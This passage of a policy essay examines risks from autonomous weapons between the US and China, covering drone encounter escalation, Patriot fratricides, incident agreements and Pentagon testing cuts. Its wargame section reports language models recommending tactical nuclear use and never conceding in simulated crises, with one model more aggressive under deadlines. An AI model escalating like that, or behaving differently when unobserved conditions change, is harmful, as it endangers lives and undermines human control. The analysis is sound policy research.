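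The Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang has called for a shared definition of human control, but it might be easier to begin with specific cases. American and Chinese officials could probably agree quickly that a captain may put a ship's guns into automatic mode against incoming missiles. They would find it far harder to agree on whether an operator must be able to recall a munition after launch. Both sides would jam radio links heavily in a war over Taiwan, and requiring recall would rule out some of the weapons best suited to fighting without those links.

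## Unintended engagements between autonomous platforms

A radio link for recalling a weapon is useful only if the operator has time to use it, and he may not when two rival autonomous craft meet. Premise 3, the claim that each side is safer when the other's AI works properly, rests largely on such encounters.

### Four causes

An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that the responsible commander or operator did not intend to attack. Four causes could produce one between rival forces, or make a small one worse:

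- Misidentification: a system works as designed but takes a fishing boat for a missile boat.
- Malfunction or compromise: the software is faulty, a sensor has failed, or an intruder has taken control.
- Bad interaction: both systems work as designed, but the rules of each provoke the other.
- Misread intent: a system does what its programmers told it to do, and the other side takes this for an order from the top.

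Misidentification can happen without AI. In August 1964, bad weather and false radar returns led American forces to believe that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them in the Gulf of Tonkin. CNAS notes that the attack appears to have been imaginary, but it helped bring the United States directly into the Vietnam War.

A military can reduce misidentification and malfunction by testing its own equipment. Harmful interactions with the other side's systems are harder to find because they depend on that side's rules, which are secret. Two Amazon sellers' pricing programs interacted badly in 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that each seller was asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, probably because its owner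 had no copy and planned to buy one from the competitor. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent in every round. It reached almost $23.7 million before a person stepped in. CNAS points to similar spirals in financial markets and adds that even fairly simple algorithms can produce them.

When one side misreads the other's intent, it fires the second shot deliberately but on a false belief about why the first was fired. Governments have always had trouble telling whether a foreign captain was acting on orders. An autonomous vessel makes this harder because it may do something no human intended. A captain can also make sense of an instruction like CNAS's example, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas a program applies its rules even when its own admiral would want it to do something else.

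Sun Chenghao, a Chinese expert writing in the same collection as Xiao, also argues that crises seldom come from a malfunction or one side's actions alone, and more often come from several parties misreading one another. His American co-author Melanie Sisson adds that there is no accepted method for estimating the likelihood of any type of AI-related military crisis, so there is no good way to rank the four causes by frequency.

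### Two patrol craft

Suppose two rival navies each send an uncrewed patrol craft into a disputed strait. Each navy has programmed its craft to answer an approaching vessel with a signal one step stronger than the last one it received. This works well with fishing boats, whose skippers see the lights or hear the siren and turn away.

The two craft are 1,000 metres apart and closing at 10 metres a second. Each takes 2 seconds to react. Each has a supervising officer on shore who needs 60 seconds to notice an alert, understand it and send an order.

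| Seconds | Craft | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Flashes its lights |
| 2 | B | Sounds a siren |
| 4 | A | Broadcasts a digital warning |
| 6 | B | Turns to block A's path |
| 8 | A | Shines a laser at B's cameras |
| 10 | B | Jams A's radio link |
| 12 | A | Fires warning shots |
| 14 | B | Fires at A |

B opens fire after seven responses, when the craft are still more than 800 metres apart and the officers need another 46 seconds. An officer who was twice as fast would still be too late. If the programs had more steps, the craft could exchange 30 responses, 15 each, in the minute the officers need.

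Neither craft has malfunctioned or misidentified anything, and both navies may have tested their programs for months against crewed boats. But either navy could have found the problem in an afternoon by running its craft against an identical one, a safety test that is in its own interest.

Any one of three changes would stop the sequence, even if only A's navy made it.

The first is a 60-second pause before A does anything that could blind, jam or damage the other craft, so A would fire its laser at 68 seconds instead of 8. B has received no stronger signal, so its program does nothing more, and A's officer can call his craft off at 60 seconds, when the two are still about 400 metres apart. The pause has to come early because, if it applied only to gunfire, B would already have jammed A's link and the officer couldn't use the extra minute to call his craft off.

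A distance rule could also work. Craft A might do nothing stronger than broadcast a warning until craft B is within 300 metres. If A detects B at 1,000 metres and they are closing at 10 metres a second, an officer has 70 seconds to decide what A should do next. At 20 metres a second, the officer has only 35. If the officer needs 60 seconds, the rule works when (D − L)/v is greater than 60, where D is the detection distance, L is the distance limit and v is the closing speed. A's navy knows L, but v depends partly on the speed the rival chooses for B.

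The last option is for A to withdraw by default. If B responds to A's lights with something stronger, A turns away. As the distance between them grows, B's program stops because it reacts only to approaching vessels. This option is the most dependable of the three because it needs neither an officer nor a radio link. It also has the most serious drawback, since a rival who discovers the rule can force A out of the strait by sounding a siren.

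In the earlier model, d is the advantage the rival gains if only one side adopts a measure. It is probably small for the pause and large for the default to withdraw, so a navy might adopt the pause on its own but want a promise from its rival before accepting the default to withdraw.

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who contributed to the same collection as Xiao, proposes a mutual pledge to require a person to authorise any use of a weapon in routine peacetime encounters. This would remove both sets of shots from the example, provided that each program treated a lost link as a refusal. It would not affect the steps at 8 and 10 seconds unless the pledge counted lasers and jammers as weapons.

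### What has happened so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed an unintended clash between two autonomous platforms. In Ukraine, interceptor drones routinely attack other drones, and some steer themselves in the last seconds, but their operators intend these attacks. The evidence on this risk comes from accidents with a single automated system and from encounters in which people made the important decisions.

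The best-documented accidents involve the American Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several contributing factors:

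- The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were very broad.
- The rules of engagement and the crew's training did not make up for this. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had done little work on false alarms.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed.

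The board also thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because the aircraft was about to change its flight path. This is evidence that pausing before firing can help, although a crew that pauses when a missile really is coming may die.

Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile, but it was a false track, probably caused by interference between radars. Their commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers became available, which the operators had not anticipated.

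The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in 2005. It blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. With so many chances for a mistake, even a very low failure rate could lead to the deaths of a few pilots.

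These accidents were between allies, who, unlike rivals, had shared procedures for identifying each other and good reason to believe each other's explanations afterwards. The cases are strong evidence that capable armed forces misidentify aircraft when using automated weapons, but they are a poor guide to whether a rival would retaliate.

On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone crashed. CNAS doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented this, because the Russians interfered on purpose. In December 2016, a Chinese navy vessel picked up an American underwater glider near the Philippines while the glider's mother ship was preparing to recover it. Beijing said the crew had found an unidentified device and removed it for the safety of shipping. It returned the glider five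 days later.

In both cases people chose to interfere with a machine, and neither led to a fight. The cases suggest that uncrewed craft make tempting targets, but they don't show that two programs will start shooting at each other. So far, the evidence for that comes from games.

### Wargames and language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes an early RAND wargame on the subject. The players managed a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had widely adopted AI and autonomous systems. Some changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. The speed of those systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

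Showing resolve in this way is risky because a rival cannot easily see the setting, and so may miss the message and encounter only a machine that acts faster. But this was a single exploratory game, and its results depended on the players and on what the designers assumed future weapons would do. It shows that people could plausibly get into this kind of trouble, but not how often they would.

More recent experiments replace the players with language models. These experiments apply more to systems that advise leaders than to patrol craft, because language models are too slow for a 2-second exchange. They are relevant to misread intent because a government might ask such a model what a rival intended by its drone's behaviour. War on the Rocks reports that some models, including China's DeepSeek, have been more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

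In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the models chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. No model ever chose to concede or withdraw; at most, they reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so testing it only without deadlines would have understated how aggressive it could be.

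The 95 per cent figure is alarming but hard to interpret. Twenty-one games is a small sample, no human teams played the same games for comparison, and a model that "launches" a weapon in a text game faces no real consequences. An escalation ladder with many nuclear options may also make players more likely to escalate.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a fictional US–China crisis in teams. The models, which are now old, then simulated the same teams. The models and humans agreed on much of the overall response, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably.

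Differences between models may matter more than their average tendency to escalate. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios for their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model tended to recommend more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and answering a short policy question is very different from advising in a crisis. But if the ranking changes with each release, a government can't learn much about its rival's AI adviser by testing its own.

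Together, the experiments make a reasonable case for keeping language models away from decisions about retaliation until people understand the models better, but the results are weak evidence about the probability of war.

### Rules written for crews

Navies have dealt with dangerous encounters before. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet aircraft flew close to one another, and ships bumped or made threatening movements. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, after only two rounds of talks.

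The agreement tells captains how to behave. As summarised by Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, ships must:

- stay well clear of each other to avoid any risk of collision;
- avoid manoeuvres that would hinder the other side's formations;
- avoid manoeuvres in busy shipping lanes;
- keep a safe distance when they are watching the other side.

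Officers from both navies also meet regularly to review incidents, which may be the most useful part. These meetings depend on captains reporting what happened, which they don't always do. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its forces that they were underreporting incidents with Russia, which weakened the American position at the annual consultations. An uncrewed craft could record every encounter automatically, though its owner would still decide what to share.

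The 1972 agreement defines military aircraft as crewed. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian pilot's behaviour over the Black Sea would have violated the agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

China was slower to accept rules of this type. China had long opposed an agreement on encounters because it would imply a Soviet-style adversarial relationship, according to a news summary from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. This is a warning for premise 4, because even a rule about keeping a safe distance can feel like a concession if signing it means accepting an unwelcome description of the relationship.

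South China Morning Post's *China, US defence chiefs agree to Asean rules on encounters between warplanes* notes that 21 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. The code is voluntary and covers safe distances, radio calls and actions to avoid. It was adopted a few months after the American cruiser Cowpens had to swerve to miss a Chinese warship. In gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*, a US Pacific Fleet official said the code was meant to prevent accidents and would not stop anyone who wanted to cause trouble.

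The two defence ministries signed their own arrangement that November, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014). It relies on the code and on the international collision regulations, which apply to both naval and merchant ships. A supplement, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015), added rules for encounters between aircraft.

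Doshi (2020) judges these memoranda less binding, detailed, operational and effective than the Soviet–American agreement they resemble. Bonnie Glaser, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MarineLink that the 2014 text sets out no consequence for breaking its terms. American and Chinese ships practised the encounter code together, but when the air rules appeared, the two air forces had no plans to do the same, according to the Lowy Institute.

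The gaps are larger for uncrewed craft. Shugart finds that the definitions in the 2014 memorandum appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum includes an instruction to commanders not to shine a laser at people on another ship, but nothing about blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link, which are the steps at 8 and 10 seconds in the example. It also forbids either side to salvage the other's military vessels without consent, a rule that would have covered the glider if it had counted as a vessel.

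The encounter code leaves out uncrewed warships too, although CNAS notes that it mentions uncrewed aircraft. The code also assumes that someone is listening on the usual radio frequency. The 2015 air rules are ambiguous when one aircraft is uncrewed and offer little guidance when both are.

The collision regulations apply to every vessel, but they give duties to a ship's master and assume that a person keeps a lookout. Someone has to decide who the master is when a ship is controlled from an office 2,000 kilometres away. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, planned mandatory rules for autonomous ships from 2028, but it has since moved the date to 2032. Its work concerns commercial shipping, so navies will have to settle the military questions among themselves.

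### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's 2021 CNAS report proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet, mainly at sea and in the air. Governments would also share information about deployments in disputed areas. Their militaries would meet to settle questions and might have a hotline for incidents as they happen. The agreement would not need to be legally binding, but it would have to be written down so that each side knew what to expect.

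Autonomous platforms have a precedent older than the Cold War in the warships and privateers that once spent months out of reach of any government, much like a drone without a radio link. Their captains followed prize law, which also covered ships' markings and the safety of crews. Although a king could not supervise his captains at sea, he could tell other kings which rules he had given them.

The proposal avoids the worst verification problem in AI arms control because it covers a drone's visible behaviour rather than its code. Horowitz and Scharre also want rules that leave whoever breaks them worse off. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. For autonomous craft they suggest a "shoot-second posture", in which a craft fires only after being fired at, so no craft would fire first if every navy followed it.

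In the patrol craft example, the outcome depends on how the rule defines firing. If warning shots count as firing, A may not fire them, and the sequence ends with jamming at 10 seconds. But if A's programmers treat warning shots as a signal and B's treat them as an attack, A fires across B's bow at 12 seconds and B shoots back at 14, and both navies believe they have kept the rule. The negotiators would need to agree on what counts as firing, and probably also on whether that includes using a laser to destroy a camera.

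Horowitz and Scharre also consider marking each craft with paint, lights or a radio signal to show how autonomous it is. A navy could put any of these markings on any boat, so they would not be proof in the way that a fighter pilot tipping his wing proves he is carrying missiles. A foreign captain would also be unlikely to interpret the markings reliably, since even operators have misunderstood the modes of their own systems, as the second Patriot accident suggests.

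Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, makes a similar proposal and puts more weight on what happens after an accident involving an autonomous system. Without an established protocol, governments would have to improvise one during a crisis. She thinks states should start early, while the technology is still taking shape. There is some Chinese interest as well. CNAS cites a February 2020 article by Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the PLA, who recommended confidence-building measures on military AI and used the 1972 agreement as his example.

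Adding drones to the existing US–China rules would close a legal gap, but it would do much less about captains who ignore those rules.

### Does each side want fewer incidents?

All of these proposals assume that both sides want to reduce the danger of an accidental clash. Shugart thinks that China deliberately raises the perception of risk to discourage American operations near its coast. If so, a rule that made encounters safer would deprive Beijing of a useful tool. It would also make it easier for the United States to conduct surveillance patrols that China wants to end.

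The record of encounters is at least consistent with this. The United States counted more than 180 coercive and risky intercepts of its aircraft in the region between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. American officials then reported a drop over several months, around when high-level military talks resumed. Accidents don't usually decline because talks resume, so a government that can reduce the risk this quickly was probably choosing the earlier level, though the figures come from only the American side.

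Suppose each act of probing brings a benefit g and has a probability q of leading to a clash in which the prober loses L. Probing is worthwhile when g is greater than qL. With g = 1, L = 100 and a clash once in 200 encounters, the expected loss is 0.5, so probing is worthwhile. If faster machines raise the chance of a clash to one in 50, the expected loss rises to 2, so probing is no longer worthwhile and the prober has its own reason to want a rule.

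But uncrewed craft may also reduce L, the prober's loss from a clash. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the prober loses only 20 in a clash between drones, then even a one-in-50 chance of a clash gives an expected loss of 0.4, and probing is worthwhile again. Shugart argues that drones could work as a safety valve, since governments can damage each other's machines without killing anyone. There might then be more clashes but fewer wars. A government that expected this would see little reason to sign an agreement to prevent the clashes.

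Ambiguity about intent is also useful to a state probing a rival, which can blame software for a deliberate collision. The two sides therefore share an interest in preventing misunderstandings about intent only when neither is trying to create them.

Rivals have much more in common on bad interactions between their autonomous platforms. Someone who uses risk to pressure a rival wants to decide how much risk to create, which is impossible if an encounter escalates from lights to gunfire in 14 seconds. According to CNAS, Chinese military doctrine puts great weight on "effective control" of a crisis. A PLA commander who is willing to frighten an American crew may still not want software to determine when shooting starts.

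CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, ran a tabletop exercise on rules for uncrewed craft. Breaking Defense reports that the experts concluded the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refuses them or later breaks them. That makes sense for a rule that craft pause, because a pause stops the escalation even when only one craft follows the rule. It makes much less sense for a rule that craft withdraw by default, because a rival navy could then gain control of the strait just by sounding warnings.

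## Whether militaries keep these measures under competitive pressure

A navy that programs its patrol craft to pause before firing can remove the pause when it expects a fight. Premise 2, that a military wants its safety measures whatever its rival does, is mostly a claim about what militaries want at such times. In the earlier model, the premise holds when a − c > d, which makes a measure worth adopting even if the rival doesn't adopt it.

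### What an unsafe weapon costs its owner

Armed forces have good selfish reasons to be careful. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, gave several in a June 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He feared that a hurried rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. A host government might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy who understood this could try to trick an American drone into attacking the wrong people.

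That last possibility matters for the model. Rivalry is usually assumed to raise d, the disadvantage of holding back alone, but a clever rival also raises a by looking for the accidents that testing would have prevented.

Bad weapons also waste money and leave soldiers without working ones. Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983 for this reason, as members of both armed services committees reminded Hegseth in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun with automated aiming, had done badly in tests. The Army spent about $1.8 billion on the gun before the Pentagon cancelled it in 1985.

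Commanders may also decline to use a weapon they don't trust. The US Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq in 2007, and they apparently never fired in combat. Popular Mechanics reported in 2008 that the robots had made unintended movements in earlier tests.

Officers also lose authority when a weapon does not follow their orders. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the last rewrite of Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he was not very worried about the next rewrite because he trusts the military to put reliability first. But he wanted Congress to set out in law the human role in decisions to use force, which suggests that he was more confident in the military's interest in reliability than in its interest in human control.

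### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth reduced the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives his reasons: an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

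Counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official as saying that the office had 94 personnel, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists authorised civilian posts by area in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), totalling 89. The lawmakers' letter gives a starting figure of 126. By any of these counts, the office lost more than 60 per cent of its civilians or civilian posts, though it later regained some posts.

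| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. On these figures, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, almost six just after them, and a little under four by January 2026. These averages don't account for differences in expertise. A torpedo expert can't do much for a programme that needs a satellite expert, and GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The reorganisation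 had also streamlined some processes.

GAO's more worrying finding, as quoted in the lawmakers' letter, is that the armed services were "potentially" using the Pentagon's fast route for buying weapons, and other rapid prototyping, to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing 15 of about 110 efforts on that route. GAO's "potentially" means it had not confirmed any case of this, but programme managers in a hurry have an obvious motive to avoid tests.

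The cuts are strong evidence that a government will give up independent checking to save time and money. They are weaker evidence about the trials, because the services' own test agencies run those. They also don't show how fear of a rival affects such decisions, since Hegseth's memo was about efficiency and didn't mention China.

He was more direct in January 2026, when he called military AI a race and said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its makers and users want. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports this remark and a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included tools for finding targets. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible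 AI. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. By February, the division that handles education on the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about the other 290, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring is the main protection against data drift, so it is a real gap if an official doesn't know whether it will happen. The gap looks more like neglect than a decision to take risks to beat China. Even without competitive pressure, a measure can lapse if nobody is assigned to carry it out.

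The test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, and the lawmakers, concerned for American taxpayers and soldiers, asked Hegseth to put them back. The reports were also one of the few places where a Chinese officer could read the Pentagon's own account of its weapons tests, including the failures.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military approved a new doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 but did not announce it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as using systems in which "a human initiates actions". A new chapter on the future of targeting describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

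This would change the officer's role from approving each action to watching for actions that should not happen. If he were distracted or slow, the weapon would fire instead of remaining inactive until he approved the action.

The doctrine also explains that the change may come because future wars will be fast and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". This is hard to reconcile with premise 2, because it makes the military's support for human approval depend on how fast its rivals' AI is. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made a similar argument when he told NOTUS that any discussion of AI policy has to include what adversaries are doing.

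The chapter describes a possible future, and other parts of the doctrine are more cautious. They warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, call for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them, and hold commanders responsible for what their forces do, whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official, responding to Bloomberg, said that a person is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", without specifying which decisions are critical, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

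### The overdue directive

Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, signed on 5 June 2026, requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Agencies must also make sure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and testing is still compulsory. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. Trump told agencies to prioritise research on all four properties and to plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

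The update to Directive 3000.09, due by 3 September, has to be consistent with both halves, which leaves its drafters a lot of room. They could treat the senior reviews as an unnecessary barrier, or keep them as the way to establish that a weapon is controllable. The memorandum also requires a new review of the directive every year, which CSIS notes is its first fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the software, but they also give anyone who finds the test rules too slow a regular chance to weaken them.

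The update apparently had not been published by early December, so nobody outside the government can say what it will require of testers. The 2023 testing rules remain in force until a new version takes effect. Congress may learn of any change first. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the secretary must tell the defence committees about a change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made.

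Anthropic supplied AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop contract terms prohibiting the use of its models for such weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. A buyer who cared only about reliability might have welcomed Amodei's warning. But the Pentagon was also defending its right to decide how to use what it buys, and a commander who has to ask a contractor's permission has lost some control too. The dispute therefore shows more about who the Pentagon thinks should exercise control than about how reliable it wants its weapons to be.

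### Congress steps in

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 five days after Trump signed the memorandum. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists what the bill would require of autonomous weapons and military AI:

- human supervisors, with the means to intervene or stop the system;
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
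- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target;
- a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The bill would also turn the directive's review process into law, add criteria for testing, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It would apply the human-judgement standard to the planning of attacks, according to NOTUS, whereas the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. Democrats wrote most of these provisions, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters evidently see no contradiction between more AI weapons and stricter rules for them.

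A law would make premise 2 matter less for the United States, because a future secretary could not drop the measures whenever a rival seemed to be catching up. The senators' interest in a law suggests that they don't expect the Pentagon to keep every measure voluntarily. Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain, and the House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill also gives new duties to the operational test office in a year when the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

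Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon planned to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the legislation needed in time, the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

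The command matters here because it affects who tests the drones. According to National Law Review, one organisation will handle technology development and developmental tests, while a joint task force for autonomous warfare handles operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate's proposal for a robotics command would also give that command authority over operational tests. A commander whose career depends on fielding drones quickly would have a say in whether they are ready. He would also command the troops who suffer if they are not, so he would have a stronger reason to be careful than a distant office. That reason doesn't apply to failures that harm only people outside his command, such as a drone hitting a civilian fishing boat.

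### Combat as the test

The Pentagon has a serious argument for moving faster. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run Project Agincourt, wrote in October that "evidence will decide outcomes", meaning that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. No system would be "declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk.

Much of this is right. A test range cannot reproduce an enemy who changes his jamming every few weeks, and a drone that passed a two-year trial may be obsolete by the time it arrives. Testing in real combat also removes the worst problem with the earlier calculation, because the drone is tested in the same conditions in which it is used.

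Delay can also kill people. Suppose enemy drones kill four soldiers a month at a base and a new gun would stop all the attacks, but the gun has faults that would kill ten people on its own side if nobody corrected them.

| Length of trial | Deaths during the delay | Deaths from remaining faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One month | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Six months | 24 | 0 | 24 |

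The one-month trial is the best choice because the most common faults usually appear early. The six-month trial is the worst, even though it finds every fault. At a base that nobody is attacking, nobody dies because of the delay, so the six-month trial is best. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that pressure need not eliminate testing. Pressure means that more people die if a trial continues into its later months, which is when testers find rare faults.

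Hegseth's memo of 28 September on defences against drones follows this logic fairly closely. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers can give temporary permission when testing indicates low or manageable risk. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should normally finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The memo keeps some testing, and repeating an identical review does waste time. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it up the chain, which makes refusing more work than approving.

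Combat is a poor test for some of the failures that matter most to a rival. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, and its unit may record a hit without learning that the target was a fuel tanker. Commanders will also notice faults that hurt their own troops much sooner than faults that hurt bystanders. In the model's terms, combat feedback captures a but very little of e, the benefit to the other side.

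Combat feedback also comes too late to prevent a war. Fighting in Iran or Ukraine can't show how an American patrol craft will behave when it first meets a Chinese one in a disputed strait. If that encounter goes badly, the first combat feedback will come from the crisis itself. West and Strasiser do include exercises in their list, and these could cover this case if somebody designs some about avoiding a fight.

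The contrast between combat and paper is also a little unfair to the old system. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that operational testing is meant to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat. Long trials are also not obviously the main cause of delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver weapons on time, and it proposes requiring mature technology, which could make rapid delivery possible. Testers who join early can help establish whether a technology is mature. The Pentagon's case is therefore convincing for cheap drones in a war already under way, but much less so for craft meant to patrol near a rival in peacetime.

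### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese experts share many of these concerns. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts complained about military data, sensors, communications networks and the difficulty of testing. Some also doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough to use and worried about what would happen if the armed forces used them anyway.

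The complaint about data is credible. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has very little combat experience to draw on when training or testing a model. It can study other countries' wars and run exercises, but it can't copy the Agincourt approach of using combat to find out what works. This should make careful peacetime testing more valuable to China than to the United States.

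Other Chinese writers stress speed. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS report, describes PLA scholar Chen Hanghui's idea that combat may one day move too fast for human thought. Armies would then have to hand more decisions to machines. The American targeting doctrine contained much the same conclusion nine years later.

The Communist Party has a political reason to prevent weapons from acting without orders, in addition to the military reason it shares with Washington. The PLA belongs to the Party rather than to the state, and political officers share authority with commanders to keep it loyal. Kania noted that Chinese leaders have traditionally wanted centralised control over their forces, which could make them reluctant to hand that control to machines.

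Yet the same concern could favour automation. PLA publications have long criticised the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Xi has also removed many senior commanders in recent years. A leader who doubts his officers' competence or loyalty may prefer software that does exactly what headquarters programmed. He would then insist on being able to direct and stop the machines from the centre, but care much less whether a lieutenant can exercise judgement over a particular attack. The Party's interest is therefore good evidence that the PLA would keep a stop command and maintain control over nuclear weapons, but poor evidence that it would require human approval of each target.

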